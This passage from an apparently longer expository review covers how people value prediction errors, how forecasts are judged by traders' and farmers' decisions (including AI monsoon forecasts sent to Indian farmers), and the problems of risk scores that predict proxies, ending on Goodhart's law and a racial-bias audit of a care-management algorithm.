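| Departure time of a flight | 6:18 | 6:13 | 6:10 | 41% |
| Lunches a colleague buys per week | 2.4 | 2 | 0 and 5 | 28% and 33% |
| Next star rating of a charger | 3.9 | 4 | 5 | 63% |

Confusion about numbers doesn't seem to explain these answers. In the lunch study, 70% of the people who answered three numeracy questions correctly guessed near a mode, compared with 33% of those who answered none correctly, though that second group had only 15 people. In another study, people didn't have to calculate anything. They chose between three models, which predicted the mean, the median and the mode for the flower, and 61% chose the mode, 26% the median and 13% the mean. In two more studies, people described their own beliefs about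 an outcome instead of reading a chart, and they were also most likely to predict the mode.

To test the second hypothesis, Dietvorst showed people the past ratings of a restaurant reviewer. When the reviewer had given only whole stars, 95% predicted a whole number. When the reviewer had given only half-star ratings (such as 3.5), 86% predicted a half-star rating.

These habits matter to anyone who infers people's beliefs from their predictions. Dietvorst mentions a 1978 study in which students predicted that they would live ten years longer than average. The study's author took this as a self-serving bias, but the students could have been roughly right if they were predicting the most common age at death. In the United States in 2015, the mean age at death was 78.9, while the most common was 87.

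The guesses are weaker evidence about how people value errors. Someone asked "How many spotted petals do you predict?" may think they should give the most likely number, as Dietvorst acknowledges, and would then answer 5 whatever they thought of large errors. A further study partly dealt with this by asking people to rate three possible predictions for a distribution where the order of their ratings would show their attitude to error. Half of the participants gave ratings that fitted only diminishing sensitivity, and 10% gave ratings that fitted only increasing sensitivity, the kind behind squared error. Most of the other participants' ratings fitted both.

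### How much worse a larger error feels

Dietvorst also asked people directly how happy they would be with errors of different sizes, on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. The averages below are for the 193 people who passed a comprehension check in the flower version.

| Error in petals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.21 | 0.69 | −0.36 | −1.03 | −1.60 | −2.11 |

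The first petal of error lowered happiness by 2.52 points and the fifth by only 0.51, whereas squared error penalises the fifth far more than the first.

A second version, in which a man bets that a die will land on 1, produced a much sharper drop. Happiness fell by 5.25 points between a perfect prediction and an error of one, and by at most 0.20 for each additional unit of error. This version is less informative because a bet on 1 loses whether the die shows 2 or 6. Dietvorst suggests that dice may have made people think in terms of right and wrong. Even in the flower version, about a quarter of participants reported only one drop in happiness, nearly always at the first unit of error.

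### Choosing between models

In the last group of studies, people watched two models make a series of predictions and then chose one to make another prediction, which determined their bonus. One model was steadier, and the other was exactly right more often but sometimes made larger errors. In study 3d, people instead chose between their own prediction and one of the models, and Dietvorst varied which model they were offered. Each study had about 500 participants. The average errors and bonuses below follow from the published designs.

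| Study | Steadier model | Model that is exact more often | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | Off by 1 eight times and by 8 once (average error 1.8, bonus $0.46) | Exact eight times, off by 9 once (average error 1.0, bonus $0.46) | 87% chose the often-exact model |
| 3b | Off by 1 to 7 every time (average error 3.2, bonus $1.07) | Exact six times, off by 3, 7 and 11 (average error 2.3, bonus $1.01) | 87% chose the often-exact model |
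| 3c | Always off by 1 (average error 1.0, bonus $0.80) | Exact twice, off by 4 four times and by 8 four times (average error 4.8, bonus $0.80) | 92% chose the steadier model |
| 3d | Always off by 1 (average error 1.0, bonus $0.90) | Exact half the time, off by 2 half the time (average error 1.0, bonus $0.90) | 36% used the steadier model when offered it; 51% used the often-exact one |

Study 3b is the most striking, because Dietvorst paid people according to squared error and most still chose the model that earned them about 6 cents less on average. But they learned the payment rule only after watching the nine trials, so to find the better-paying model they would have had to remember each model's errors and square them. Some may not have known that their choice would earn them less.

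Studies 3a and 3b also can't separate diminishing sensitivity from a plain preference for a small average absolute error, since the model that people favoured had the smaller one in both. They are still good evidence against squared error as a description of what people like. Study 3c shows that most people don't care only about perfect predictions. Only Study 3d holds the average error equal, so it is the best of the four for testing whether people will accept larger errors for a better chance of being right. The difference of 15 percentage points suggests that some will. Dietvorst found the same preference in a supplementary study where people chose between the two models.

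A single formula doesn't fit the results well. Under e^α, someone who guesses five petals in the first study must have an α below about 0.22, and someone who prefers the steadier model in study 3c must have an α above about 0.13. If participants in the two studies were alike, at least 60% of people would need an α between those two values. It seems more likely that people use different standards when they guess than when they judge a record of errors.

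### Why people reject algorithms that err

In Study 3d, many people also refused a model that predicted better than they did. Participants' own predictions during the practice trials were off by 1.77 on average, and only 11 of 501 people beat the model. Yet about half rejected even the version that was often exactly right.

In five studies reported in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants watch an algorithm make forecasts, a human make them, both or neither. Participants then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues named this behaviour "algorithm aversion" and argued that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

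Another explanation, which doesn't assume that people hold algorithms to a different standard from humans, is diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each additional unit of error matters less to them. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, who were less willing to use the best possible algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict. The algorithm is seldom exactly right in such tasks, and people's own guesses may seem more likely to be perfect because they vary more. *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, a Chicago Booth article on these experiments, reports that the pattern held even when participants recognised that the algorithm was better on average. Participants would also pay more to upgrade to a model with a higher chance of perfection than to one with the same expected earnings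 but a lower chance.

Later work has not found a general dislike of algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, a preregistered experiment, Antoniou (2025) found that people evaluating answers to economic questions did not systematically prefer human answers. Both results are consistent with the 2015 finding, which concerns how people respond after watching an algorithm make mistakes. In *An example data analysis*, Collins reproduced the analysis of the first 2015 study but did not test whether new participants would behave the same way.

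There may be easier remedies than retraining the model. Chicago Booth describes a study in which people who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal kept to human forecasts, even though they expected the algorithm to do better. They were comparing the algorithm with a target instead of with themselves, so an app could show them its track record alongside their own. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* describes another remedy, letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts slightly. The paper also cites a survey of 240 firms in which those that used forecasting algorithms made fewer errors, but the algorithms may not be the cause, since better-run firms may be more likely to adopt them.

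### Whether to build models this way

Dietvorst argues that matching models to people's preferences would probably lead more people to use them and benefit from their predictions. Chicago Booth's video compares such a model to a minivan, which a manufacturer should design for the families who will buy it, not for racing drivers.

Study 3d supports this argument, but the gain was small. In the paid round, the model's predictions were off by 0.96 on average and people's own by 1.67, a difference worth about 7 cents. The share of people who used the model rose from 36% to 51%, so the average participant earned about 1 cent more. The two versions of the model were equally accurate on average, so the study didn't test whether wider use can make up for worse predictions. At those rates of use, a more popular model could lose about 30% of the standard model's advantage over people's own guesses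 before the average person earned less. But people who would have used the standard model anyway would earn less with any loss of accuracy. In study 3b, where participants couldn't rely on their own predictions, the popular model only cost them money.

The contrast in study 3d was also extreme, because one of the models was never right. A real model trained on squared error would sometimes be right, so offering people a different model might change their behaviour less. A model that predicts the mean and one that predicts the mode would give the same number for outcomes with a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, but Dietvorst chose distributions that made their predictions differ. When the mean and mode differ, developers would also have to approximate the mode for continuous outcomes, because no scoring function can pick it out.

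All the participants were online workers, who could earn a bonus of at most $1.21 for a prediction. Travellers using the airport app have more to lose, and if it showed the mode, they might like its record and still miss their flights. Dietvorst leaves open which penalty a model should use when people's feelings about error conflict with their other interests.

Whether developers should build the preference into a model also depends on its cause. Dietvorst suggests several causes, including that people remember errors only as "right", "close" and "way off", and that they have learned the preference from contests in which only the best answer wins. If poor memory is the cause, a summary of each model's record might change people's choices, and developers would have little reason to build the preference in. If people truly value being right, as a sports fan might, developers have good reason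 to do so. The studies weren't designed to tell these causes apart.

People do consider bad outcomes when they have to live through them. In *Chasing Tails*, Kagan, Hyndman and Davis (2026) had online participants choose between uncertain waits and then sit through one of them. In the first experiment, avoiding an extra minute of average waiting was worth about $0.10 to people, and avoiding an extra minute of standard deviation, a measure of spread, was worth about $0.05. In another experiment, people chose between waits with the same mean of nine minutes and the same variance. Between 76% and 84% preferred a small chance of a very long wait to a larger chance of a moderately long one. The average wait in the worst cases predicted such choices well.

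The experiments also let people choose which part of the distribution to learn about. In pairwise comparisons, 78% preferred information about the longest waits to information about the middle of the range, and 68% preferred it to information about the shortest. These results suggest that an app that gives only the most likely time leaves out what most people would ask for. They don't refute diminishing sensitivity, because the experiments measured feelings about waiting, not about errors. A person can dread a 15-minute wait and still see little difference between predictions that are off by eight minutes and by nine.

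### Showing a range or the whole distribution

An app that estimates a time as a range can be right more often without hiding the risk of delay. In *How Should Time Estimates Be Structured to Increase Customer Satisfaction?*, Hu, Gaertig and Dietvorst (2025) ran eight preregistered experiments with 5,323 participants, who saw an app's time estimates alongside a set of actual times. Participants rated the app more highly when it gave a range.

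An earlier version of the work, *How Should Time Estimates be Structured to Increase Consumer Satisfaction?* (2021), reports ratings of an imaginary food delivery app that took 45 minutes on average. On a seven-point scale, people gave the app 4.81 when it predicted 45 minutes, 5.32 when it predicted 40–50 and 5.37 when it predicted 35–55. In a separate study, a range of 15–75 minutes scored 4.32, compared with 4.62 for the single number, so a company can't please customers just by making its range wide enough to always be right. People also preferred ranges to a single cautious estimate at the range's upper end, which suggests they weren't only trying to avoid late deliveries.

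A rating shows whether people like an estimate but doesn't measure whether it helps them. The upper end of the 35–55 range is useful to someone with a deadline, though, because about 90% of deliveries arrive by then. That is close to the 8/9-quantile that suited the airport traveller.

In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) measured decisions directly. They showed 408 people bus arrival forecasts in one of ten formats and asked them, up to 40 times, when they would go to the stop. In one scenario, people earned 8 coins for each minute of television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the bus stop. The coins determined a real bonus, and people found out after each choice whether they had caught the bus.

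The simplest format gave only the bus's most probable arrival time. The most successful was a quantile dotplot, a chart of 50 dots, each standing for a 2% chance that the bus arrives around that time. If three dots lie to the left of the time a rider plans to reach the stop, the rider has a 6% chance of missing the bus. By the end, people with this chart made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the most probable time. Their choices were also more consistent. A curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each moment worked nearly as well.

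Short messages telling riders the time after which the bus had a 99% or 60% chance of arriving helped almost as much as the best charts, but the equivalent message for 85% hardly helped. A single percentage can't suit every rider, but that doesn't explain why the 85% message did worst.

This experiment is closer to an ordinary decision than a guess about petals, and it counts against showing only the mode. But Fernandes and colleagues based the value of each minute on a survey of ten bus riders, and participants had dozens of attempts with immediate feedback, while real riders rarely get such clear feedback. The experiment also didn't test a single recommended departure time based on those values, which might have worked as well as a chart. In pilot tests, adding the most likely time to a display made little difference to people's choices, so an app could probably show it alongside the chart.

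Kagan and colleagues found that even rough information about a distribution changed how people valued a wait. Compared with when they saw only the minimum and maximum, people demanded 16 to 18 cents less when they learned that short waits were likely, and 4 to 8 cents more when they learned that long waits were likely. Dividing the range into three parts and giving the chance of each worked about as well as giving every probability. A company could easily provide this information, but when long waits are common it has a reason not to, because customers would find the wait less acceptable.

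### Which errors app users mind

Dietvorst treats an early error and a late error of the same size as equally bad, and calls this an assumption of convenience. The delivery experiments show why it can fail. People preferred a navigation app to give its best guess, but they liked overestimates from a food delivery app at least as much as best guesses. Preferences also varied within food delivery, depending on how much people would welcome an early delivery. In the 2021 version, people who imagined ordering dinner from work rated best guesses about 4.6 and cautious estimates about 4.3, while the ratings were reversed for people who imagined ordering dessert from home.

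In *Designing for User-facing Uncertainty in Everyday Sensing and Prediction*, Kay (2016) developed a survey for yes-or-no predictions. It asks people how acceptable they would find an app with given rates of missed events and false alarms, and whether they would use it. Developers of such apps often report the F1 score, which weights the two kinds of error equally. The survey included an alarm that alerts the police and one that sends a text message. Kay found that people's tolerance for the two kinds of error changed with the interface, even when the prediction problem was the same. A developer who adds a new kind of alert to an existing sensor may therefore need to survey users again, even if the model hasn't changed.

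## Forecasts judged by what users do with them

In surveys like Kay's, people say which errors they would accept. Researchers can also judge a forecast by tracking the decisions people make with it and working out what they gain. They have done this most often for traders, who measure their gains in money, and more recently for farmers, who also care about other things.

### Why firms paid for forecasts that looked no better than naive ones

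Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why profit-maximising firms buy professional forecasts when a naive model, such as one that predicts no change, often has about the same average error. They compared the usual error measures with the profits that forecasts would have earned, and found only very weak relationships. Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, report that the study used forecasts of the interest rate on US Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt. They add that the correlation between profit and root mean squared error wasn't significant and often had the wrong sign, meaning that forecasts with larger errors earned more. Profit did rise significantly with directional accuracy, the share of forecasts that correctly predicted a rise or a fall.

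To calculate profits, researchers need a trading rule. Dorfman and McIntosh used one similar to Leitch and Tanner's, in which a trader buys one contract if the forecast is for a higher price and sells one if it is for a lower price. For each period,

profit = s × (change in price) − trading costs

where s is 1 after a forecast of a rise and −1 after a forecast of a fall. The size of the forecast change doesn't appear in the formula. The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* gives an extreme example, in which a price rises by 0.5 every period. One forecaster always predicts a fall of 0.5, an error of 1, and another always predicts a rise of 100.5, an error of 100. The first has by far the lower squared error, but a trader who follows the first loses 0.5 every period, and one who follows the second gains 0.5.

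The link between profit and direction is therefore partly built into the rule. A trader who bought more contracts when the forecast rise was larger would also care about its size. Even under the simple rule, a trader who is right about nine moves of $1 and wrong about one of $20 has a directional accuracy of 90% and loses $11. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2011), in *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts*, accordingly recommend scores that reflect both the direction and the size of the price move. *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* (2015) also found that profit was more closely related to direction than to the size of the error, but noted that getting the direction right is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade.

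Dorfman and McIntosh tested whether the measure for judging forecasts would have made a difference to someone trading hog futures. They used three sets of quarterly price forecasts, from an economic model, a statistical model and experts at the University of Missouri. Each quarter from 1977 to 1992, a simulated trader followed whichever forecaster had done best on a given measure over the previous year. Choosing by squared error earned an average of $341 a quarter, while choosing by past profit earned $669. Choosing by a third measure, which allowed for the trader's dislike of risk, earned between $669 and $911, depending on how strong they assumed that dislike to be.

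The $328 gap in average profit between squared error and past profit could easily be luck. Profits had a standard deviation of $2,000 to $2,200, so with 64 quarters each average has a standard error of about $260.

In electricity trading, a more accurate price forecast does not always bring more profit. The review *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) lists the move from statistical to economic evaluation as a trend in the field. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) compared several methods with a standard benchmark. In one of its datasets, improvements in accuracy had no apparent correlation with improvements in profit per trade. In several cases, lower total profits accompanied a notably lower squared error.

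Leitch and Tanner's explanation shows how a forecast with an unimpressive average error could be worth buying, but it doesn't show that the forecasts firms bought predicted direction well. *Directional accuracy tests of long-term interest rate forecasts* (2003) examined the economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel and found that few had predicted the direction of long-term rates well enough to rule out chance, so some firms may have wasted their money.

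### Why squared error blurs a storm

Weather models can have a small average error and still be wrong about what matters to users, because of how squared error treats uncertainty about location. Suppose a storm is equally likely to drop 40 mm of rain on either of two villages and will leave the other dry. A model can predict the storm in one village, 20 mm in both, or no rain at all.

| Forecast for the two villages | Squared error if the storm hits the first | Squared error if it hits the second | Average |
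|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm and 0 mm | 0 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 20 mm and 20 mm | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 0 mm and 0 mm | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on one of two equally likely villages, and forecasts are scored by squared error. Predicting the storm in the wrong village scores twice as badly as predicting no storm, because the score counts both the rain that was missed and the rain that was wrongly predicted. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The best expected score goes to a forecast of 20 mm in both villages, which never happens. If the authorities warn of floods at 30 mm, a model trained on this score would never trigger a warning, although one village is certain to flood. With four possible villages, the best forecast would be 10 mm in each. Forecasts therefore predict weaker extremes further ahead, as the storm's position becomes less certain.

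This matters for new weather models that use machine learning instead of solving the equations of physics. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, explain that developers typically train these models to minimise the average error of a short global forecast, often only six hours ahead. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own output as the next input.

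Developers can avoid the incentive to blur by training a model to produce an ensemble, which is a set of alternative forecasts, and scoring the whole set. One such score, the continuous ranked probability score, is

average gap between the members and the outcome − ½ × average gap between two randomly chosen members

If half the members of an ensemble predict 40 mm for a village and half predict none, the ensemble scores 20 − 10 = 10 whether the storm hits the village or misses it (lower is better). If every member predicts 20 mm, it scores 20. The model now does best by showing the storm at full strength in some members and leaving it out of others. But scoring each village separately doesn't reward the model for putting the storm in exactly one of them, so an ensemble whose members show rain in both villages or in neither can score just as well.

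Masiwal and colleagues' tests included two recent models that produce ensembles. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model published in *Nature* in 2025, learns the range of weather that could follow from recent conditions. The other, a version of Google's NeuralGCM described in a 2026 paper, combines physics with a neural network. Over the next 15 days, both gave better probabilities for the start of the monsoon than historical averages did on all three probabilistic scores. But a third ensemble model, FuXi-S2S, did worse than historical averages on the Brier score, and all the ensembles tended to be overconfident. GenCast needed about 100 times as much computing time as the other machine learning models. Producing an ensemble removes one reason for blurring, but the probabilities still need checking.

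### Choosing a weather model for farmers

Masiwal and colleagues wanted to know which weather models could help Indian farmers decide when to plant. Farmers who rely on rain often plant when the monsoon arrives. If they plant after an early burst of rain and a long dry spell follows, the crop may fail. General-purpose weather scores, such as the error in predicted air pressure patterns high above the ground, don't show whether a model can predict such a dry spell.

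The researchers began with a definition of onset that agricultural scientists had designed for planting. Onset is the first day of the first five-day wet spell with at least the amount of rain typical of such spells in that place, as long as no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. Applying this definition 15 days ahead would require predicting rain 45 days ahead, which is too far. They therefore dropped the dry-spell condition and counted only wet spells after 2 June, the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala in the far south. This removed about 74% of false onsets, but the definition can't recognise a true onset in May.

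Masiwal and colleagues tested six machine learning models and one leading physics-based model, IFS, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs. They produced forecasts twice a week from the beginning of May, as a weather service would, so that the models could predict an onset that didn't come. Many earlier tests instead started each forecast shortly before a known event. They measured the average error in days and also counted misses and false alarms. A forecast up to 15 days ahead was a false alarm if it put the onset more than three days from the true date.

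In the central part of the country, most models predicted the onset date up to 15 days ahead about two days more accurately than the historical average did. They also missed fewer onsets, with about the same rate of false alarms. At 16 to 30 days, most were no better than the historical average. The recent test period had only six monsoons, too few for a firm ranking, and no model was consistently best across measures and regions. FuXi, for example, was competitive on other measures but never predicted an onset in some summers. Blurred rainfall forecasts that never reach the threshold for a wet spell would have this effect, but they may not be the cause, since FuXi-S2S had the same problem even though it produces an ensemble.

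For a government programme in 2025, the team chose NeuralGCM and AIFS, the European centre's machine learning model. A press release from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which led the evaluation, says these two "consistently outperformed" the others, but the paper doesn't support this. The choice also depended on practical matters, such as GenCast's computing time and the lack of public code for FuXi-S2S.

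The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached mainland India eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks. The table shows how the two models did in central India.

| Forecast | Average error | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average, 1–15 days ahead | 6.0 days | 17.5% | 39.0% |
| AIFS, 1–15 days ahead | 2.3 days | 3.8% | 18.5% |
| NeuralGCM, 1–15 days ahead | 2.5 days | 8.2% | 17.0% |
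| Historical average, 16–30 days ahead | 6.0 days | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| AIFS, 16–30 days ahead | 6.8 days | 34.0% | 23.9% |
| NeuralGCM, 16–30 days ahead | 4.9 days | 29.9% | 11.8% |

At shorter range, AIFS raised fewer false alarms and NeuralGCM missed slightly fewer onsets. A farmer with no savings, for whom planting too early would be a disaster, might prefer AIFS. At longer range, AIFS was worse than the historical average on every measure. These figures come from one season and ten large areas, so they are weak evidence of which model will do better next year.

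### Probabilities for farmers who differ

The right response to a forecast depends on the farm, so even a perfect choice of model wouldn't settle what to tell farmers. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, give the example of a 30% chance that the first rains are a false start. A family that lives entirely off its crop may find planting too risky, while one with irrigation, drought-tolerant seed or a wage from outside farming may go ahead. No single instruction to plant or wait can suit both, and the forecaster doesn't know which family is which.

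Aitken and colleagues proved that every farmer does at least as well on average with calibrated probabilities as with a yes-or-no message based on them, because a farmer can reduce a probability to "likely" or "unlikely" but can't recover it from either word. The proof assumes that farmers understand the probability. Whether they do depends on how the message is worded, so the team tested messages with focus groups.

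Their second argument is that forecasters usually compare a new model with the historical distribution of onset dates, which leaves out what farmers already know. At one location in the study, that distribution gives a 9% chance of onset in the week after 26 June. But a farmer who has seen no sustained rain by 26 June can rule out all the earlier dates. Only about 21% of the distribution remains, and 9% is 42% of that, so the chance of onset in the coming week is 42%. A farmer could work this out roughly without any weather model.

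A model that predicted 25% for that week might look like an improvement on the historical average, yet a farmer who believed it would be worse informed than before. Aitken and colleagues therefore conclude that forecasters shouldn't send out forecasts that can't beat the updated historical figure, which they call the "evolving-expectations" baseline. NeuralGCM on its own didn't beat this baseline consistently, and beyond the first week or so it did worse on some measures, even after the team had corrected its overconfidence.

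The team used a statistical model to combine the updated historical probabilities with the rainfall that AIFS and NeuralGCM predict. The model gives the chance of onset in each of the next four weeks, and the chance that it comes later. It learns how much weight to give each source at each forecast range. It also gives less weight to a predicted wet spell at times of year when such spells are usually false starts.

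In tests on 2000–2024, with each year scored by a model fitted to the others, the blend's Brier score for the week ahead was about 15% better than the updated baseline's and 25% better than the static baseline's. Part of the gain over the static baseline therefore came from knowing that the rains hadn't started yet. The advantage shrank for later weeks but lasted through all four. The weather models had trained on many of those years, which could have inflated the results. In 1965–1978, which they hadn't trained on, the gains were smaller and lasted three weeks.

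India's agriculture ministry sent the forecasts by text message to 38 million farmers in 13 states in 2025, updating them weekly. The blend's Brier score was about 20% better than the static average's that year, mainly because the average did badly in an unusual season. The blend was about as accurate as in a typical year. In seven of the 28 areas covered, the onset, by the agricultural definition, came before the first message. Aitken and colleagues excluded forecasts sent after the onset from their evaluation. That is reasonable for judging the model, but it means the evaluation doesn't measure whether farmers got a forecast in time to use it.

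A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction* (Gupta, Aitken and colleagues, 2026), tested the same seven models on false onsets, which are early wet spells followed by long dry ones. In central India, the ensembles were more useful than historical odds at all ranges up to 30 days. Single forecasts were good for about ten days and then weakened. The models were again overconfident when they gave high probabilities, which is dangerous for a farmer deciding whether to trust the first rain.

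### Whether changed decisions show that a forecast helps

An accurate forecast has no value to a farmer who would have done the same thing without it. Before the 2025 programme, Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and three colleagues ran a randomised trial of monsoon forecasts in about 250 Indian villages. According to the Institute's press release, they learned that after hearing the monsoon had reached the southern tip of India, farmers often waited until it reached their own fields. By then it can be too late to change crops, plant more land or take a job in the city. With about a month's notice, farmers adjusted their plans. Aitken and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that such forecasts change planting and spending on inputs. The trial used an earlier forecast, so it doesn't show how farmers responded to the 2025 messages. The researchers planned surveys to find out how many farmers had read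 those messages and acted on them.

Aitken and colleagues argue that surveys of this kind, which measure decisions, are a better test of a forecast than harvests or profits. One reason is that all the farmers in a single-season trial have the same weather. Suppose the forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood, farmers pay for precautions and no flood comes. A trial that year would find that the forecast cost them money, however many farmers took part. To measure the average benefit, researchers would have to repeat the trial over many years and regions.

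The other reason is that farmers may sensibly give up some income for safety. In Aitken and colleagues' example, a farmer can buy insurance against drought, which happens in 10% of years.

| Farmer's income | No drought | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| Without insurance | 100 | 0 |
| With insurance | 81 | 16 |

They measure the farmer's well-being by the square root of income, so losing the last 16 units lowers it much more than losing 16 out of 100. Without a forecast, the farmer does better uninsured, with an average income of 90 and an average well-being of 9. Suppose an accurate forecast rules out drought in 80% of years and gives a 50% chance of it in the rest. The farmer then buys insurance only in the risky years. Average well-being rises to 9.3, but average income falls to 89.7, so someone who looked only at profits would conclude that the forecast had done harm.

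The example is convincing about profits, but it doesn't show that changed decisions are enough to establish a benefit. Aitken and colleagues proved that the number of farmers who benefit is at least the expected number who change a decision in a given season. The proof assumes that the forecasts are calibrated, that they include everything farmers think the forecaster already knows, and that farmers choose what is best for them given the forecast. Under these assumptions, a changed decision almost has to be an improvement.

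Counting changed decisions can be badly misleading if the forecast is bad. Suppose a faulty forecast gives a 50% chance of drought every year, although the true chance is still 10%. A farmer who believes it buys insurance every year, and income falls from 90 to 74.5 and well-being from 9 to 8.5. Every farmer who trusted the forecast would have changed a decision and ended up worse off. The count measures only the forecast's influence. Showing that this influence is likely to be good requires separate tests of calibration, against a baseline that includes what farmers know. The team ran such tests on the blended model, so its case is much stronger than if it had only counted decisions.

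The count also doesn't measure how much anyone gains. The economist Michael Kremer, a co-author of both monsoon papers, says in the press release that such forecasts are likely to earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. That estimate may be right, but a survey of changed decisions couldn't confirm it. A government choosing between forecasts and an alternative such as irrigation would need evidence about outcomes over several seasons.

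Finally, the theory assumes that one farmer's choice doesn't affect another's income. This is reasonable when the forecast reaches one farmer, or 250 villages. The press release quotes Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh who switched to more lucrative crops because the forecast suggested a long enough season. If millions of farmers received the same message and made the same switch, the price of those crops could fall, and some farmers might have been better off keeping to their original plans.

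## Risk scores that predict a recorded substitute for the goal

The monsoon researchers could define onset to suit planting because weather records contain daily rainfall. Hospitals don't record which patients most need help, and courts have no list of every crime that defendants commit. Developers of risk scores therefore predict what organisations do record, such as medical spending, arrests or billing codes, much as video sites predict clicks. More data and better methods can make predictions of spending more accurate, but they don't make spending a better measure of need.

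### What selecting on a proxy loses

Suppose a hospital has a programme for patients with the greatest medical needs, with room for 1% of its patients, and it picks those with the highest spending. Let G be need and M be spending, each measured in standard deviations from its average. If both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and have a correlation of ρ, then

G = ρM + √(1 − ρ²) × E

where E is the part of need that spending doesn't reflect. E averages zero whatever the spending, so it also averages zero among the selected patients. Therefore

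average need of selected patients = ρ × their average spending

Suppose a hospital selects the 1% of patients with the highest risk scores, and both the scores and patients' needs are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.6. The top 1% of scores average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected patients' need averages 0.6 × 2.67 = 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. If the hospital could rank patients by need, that average would be 2.67. Ranking by risk score gives places to only about 19% of the neediest 1%.

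This assumes that the hospital knows each patient's spending exactly. If it instead uses predictions that correlate at 0.8 with spending and carry no other information about need, the average need falls to 0.8 × 0.6 × 2.67 = 1.28. A better model of spending can raise this to at most 1.6.

| Share of patients selected | Average spending | Average need | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
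| 1% | 2.67 | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.02 | 1.35 |

The gap grows as the hospital becomes more selective, but the average need of the patients it picks also rises. Under these assumptions, using the proxy is wasteful but never harmful.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy can do even worse once people start to rely on it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone puts pressure on it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms by which this happens.

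| Mechanism | What goes wrong | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects large errors | Any selection on an imperfect proxy |
| Extremal | At extreme scores, the proxy relates to the goal differently | Selection strong enough to reach those scores |
| Causal | The decision-maker's own action breaks the link between proxy and goal | An intervention, but no strategic behaviour |
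| Adversarial | Other people, with goals of their own, respond to the proxy | Strategic behaviour |

The hospital's loss in the calculation above is regressional. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect can't be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, by using Bayesian statistics. Both claims are true of the hospital. It can correct its estimate of the selected patients' need from 2.67 to 1.6, but it still picks the same patients because the correction shrinks every patient's estimate by the same proportion.

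Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate extremal effects with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage from heavy optimisation depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. Suppose 1% of patients have an enormous one-off bill after an accident, unrelated to their long-term health. The top 1% by spending would then all be accident victims, whose need for the programme is only average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the term "weak Goodhart's law" for cases like this, where over-optimising is useless for the goal, and "strong Goodhart's law" for cases where it is harmful.

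A causal effect can occur without anyone trying to game the score. For example, a hospital that negotiates lower prices reduces spending without making anyone healthier. Adversarial effects require people who understand the score and care about the result. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, describe a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have given people with kidney disease a reason to neglect their kidneys. This was one of the reasons the proposal was rejected.

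### A care score that predicted spending

The best-known audit of a mismatched target found an error that didn't depend on this pressure, because spending was already a biased measure of need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra appointments and dedicated nurses. The score used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the next year's medical costs. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

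The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records from 2013 to 2015. The score predicted costs with almost no bias. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

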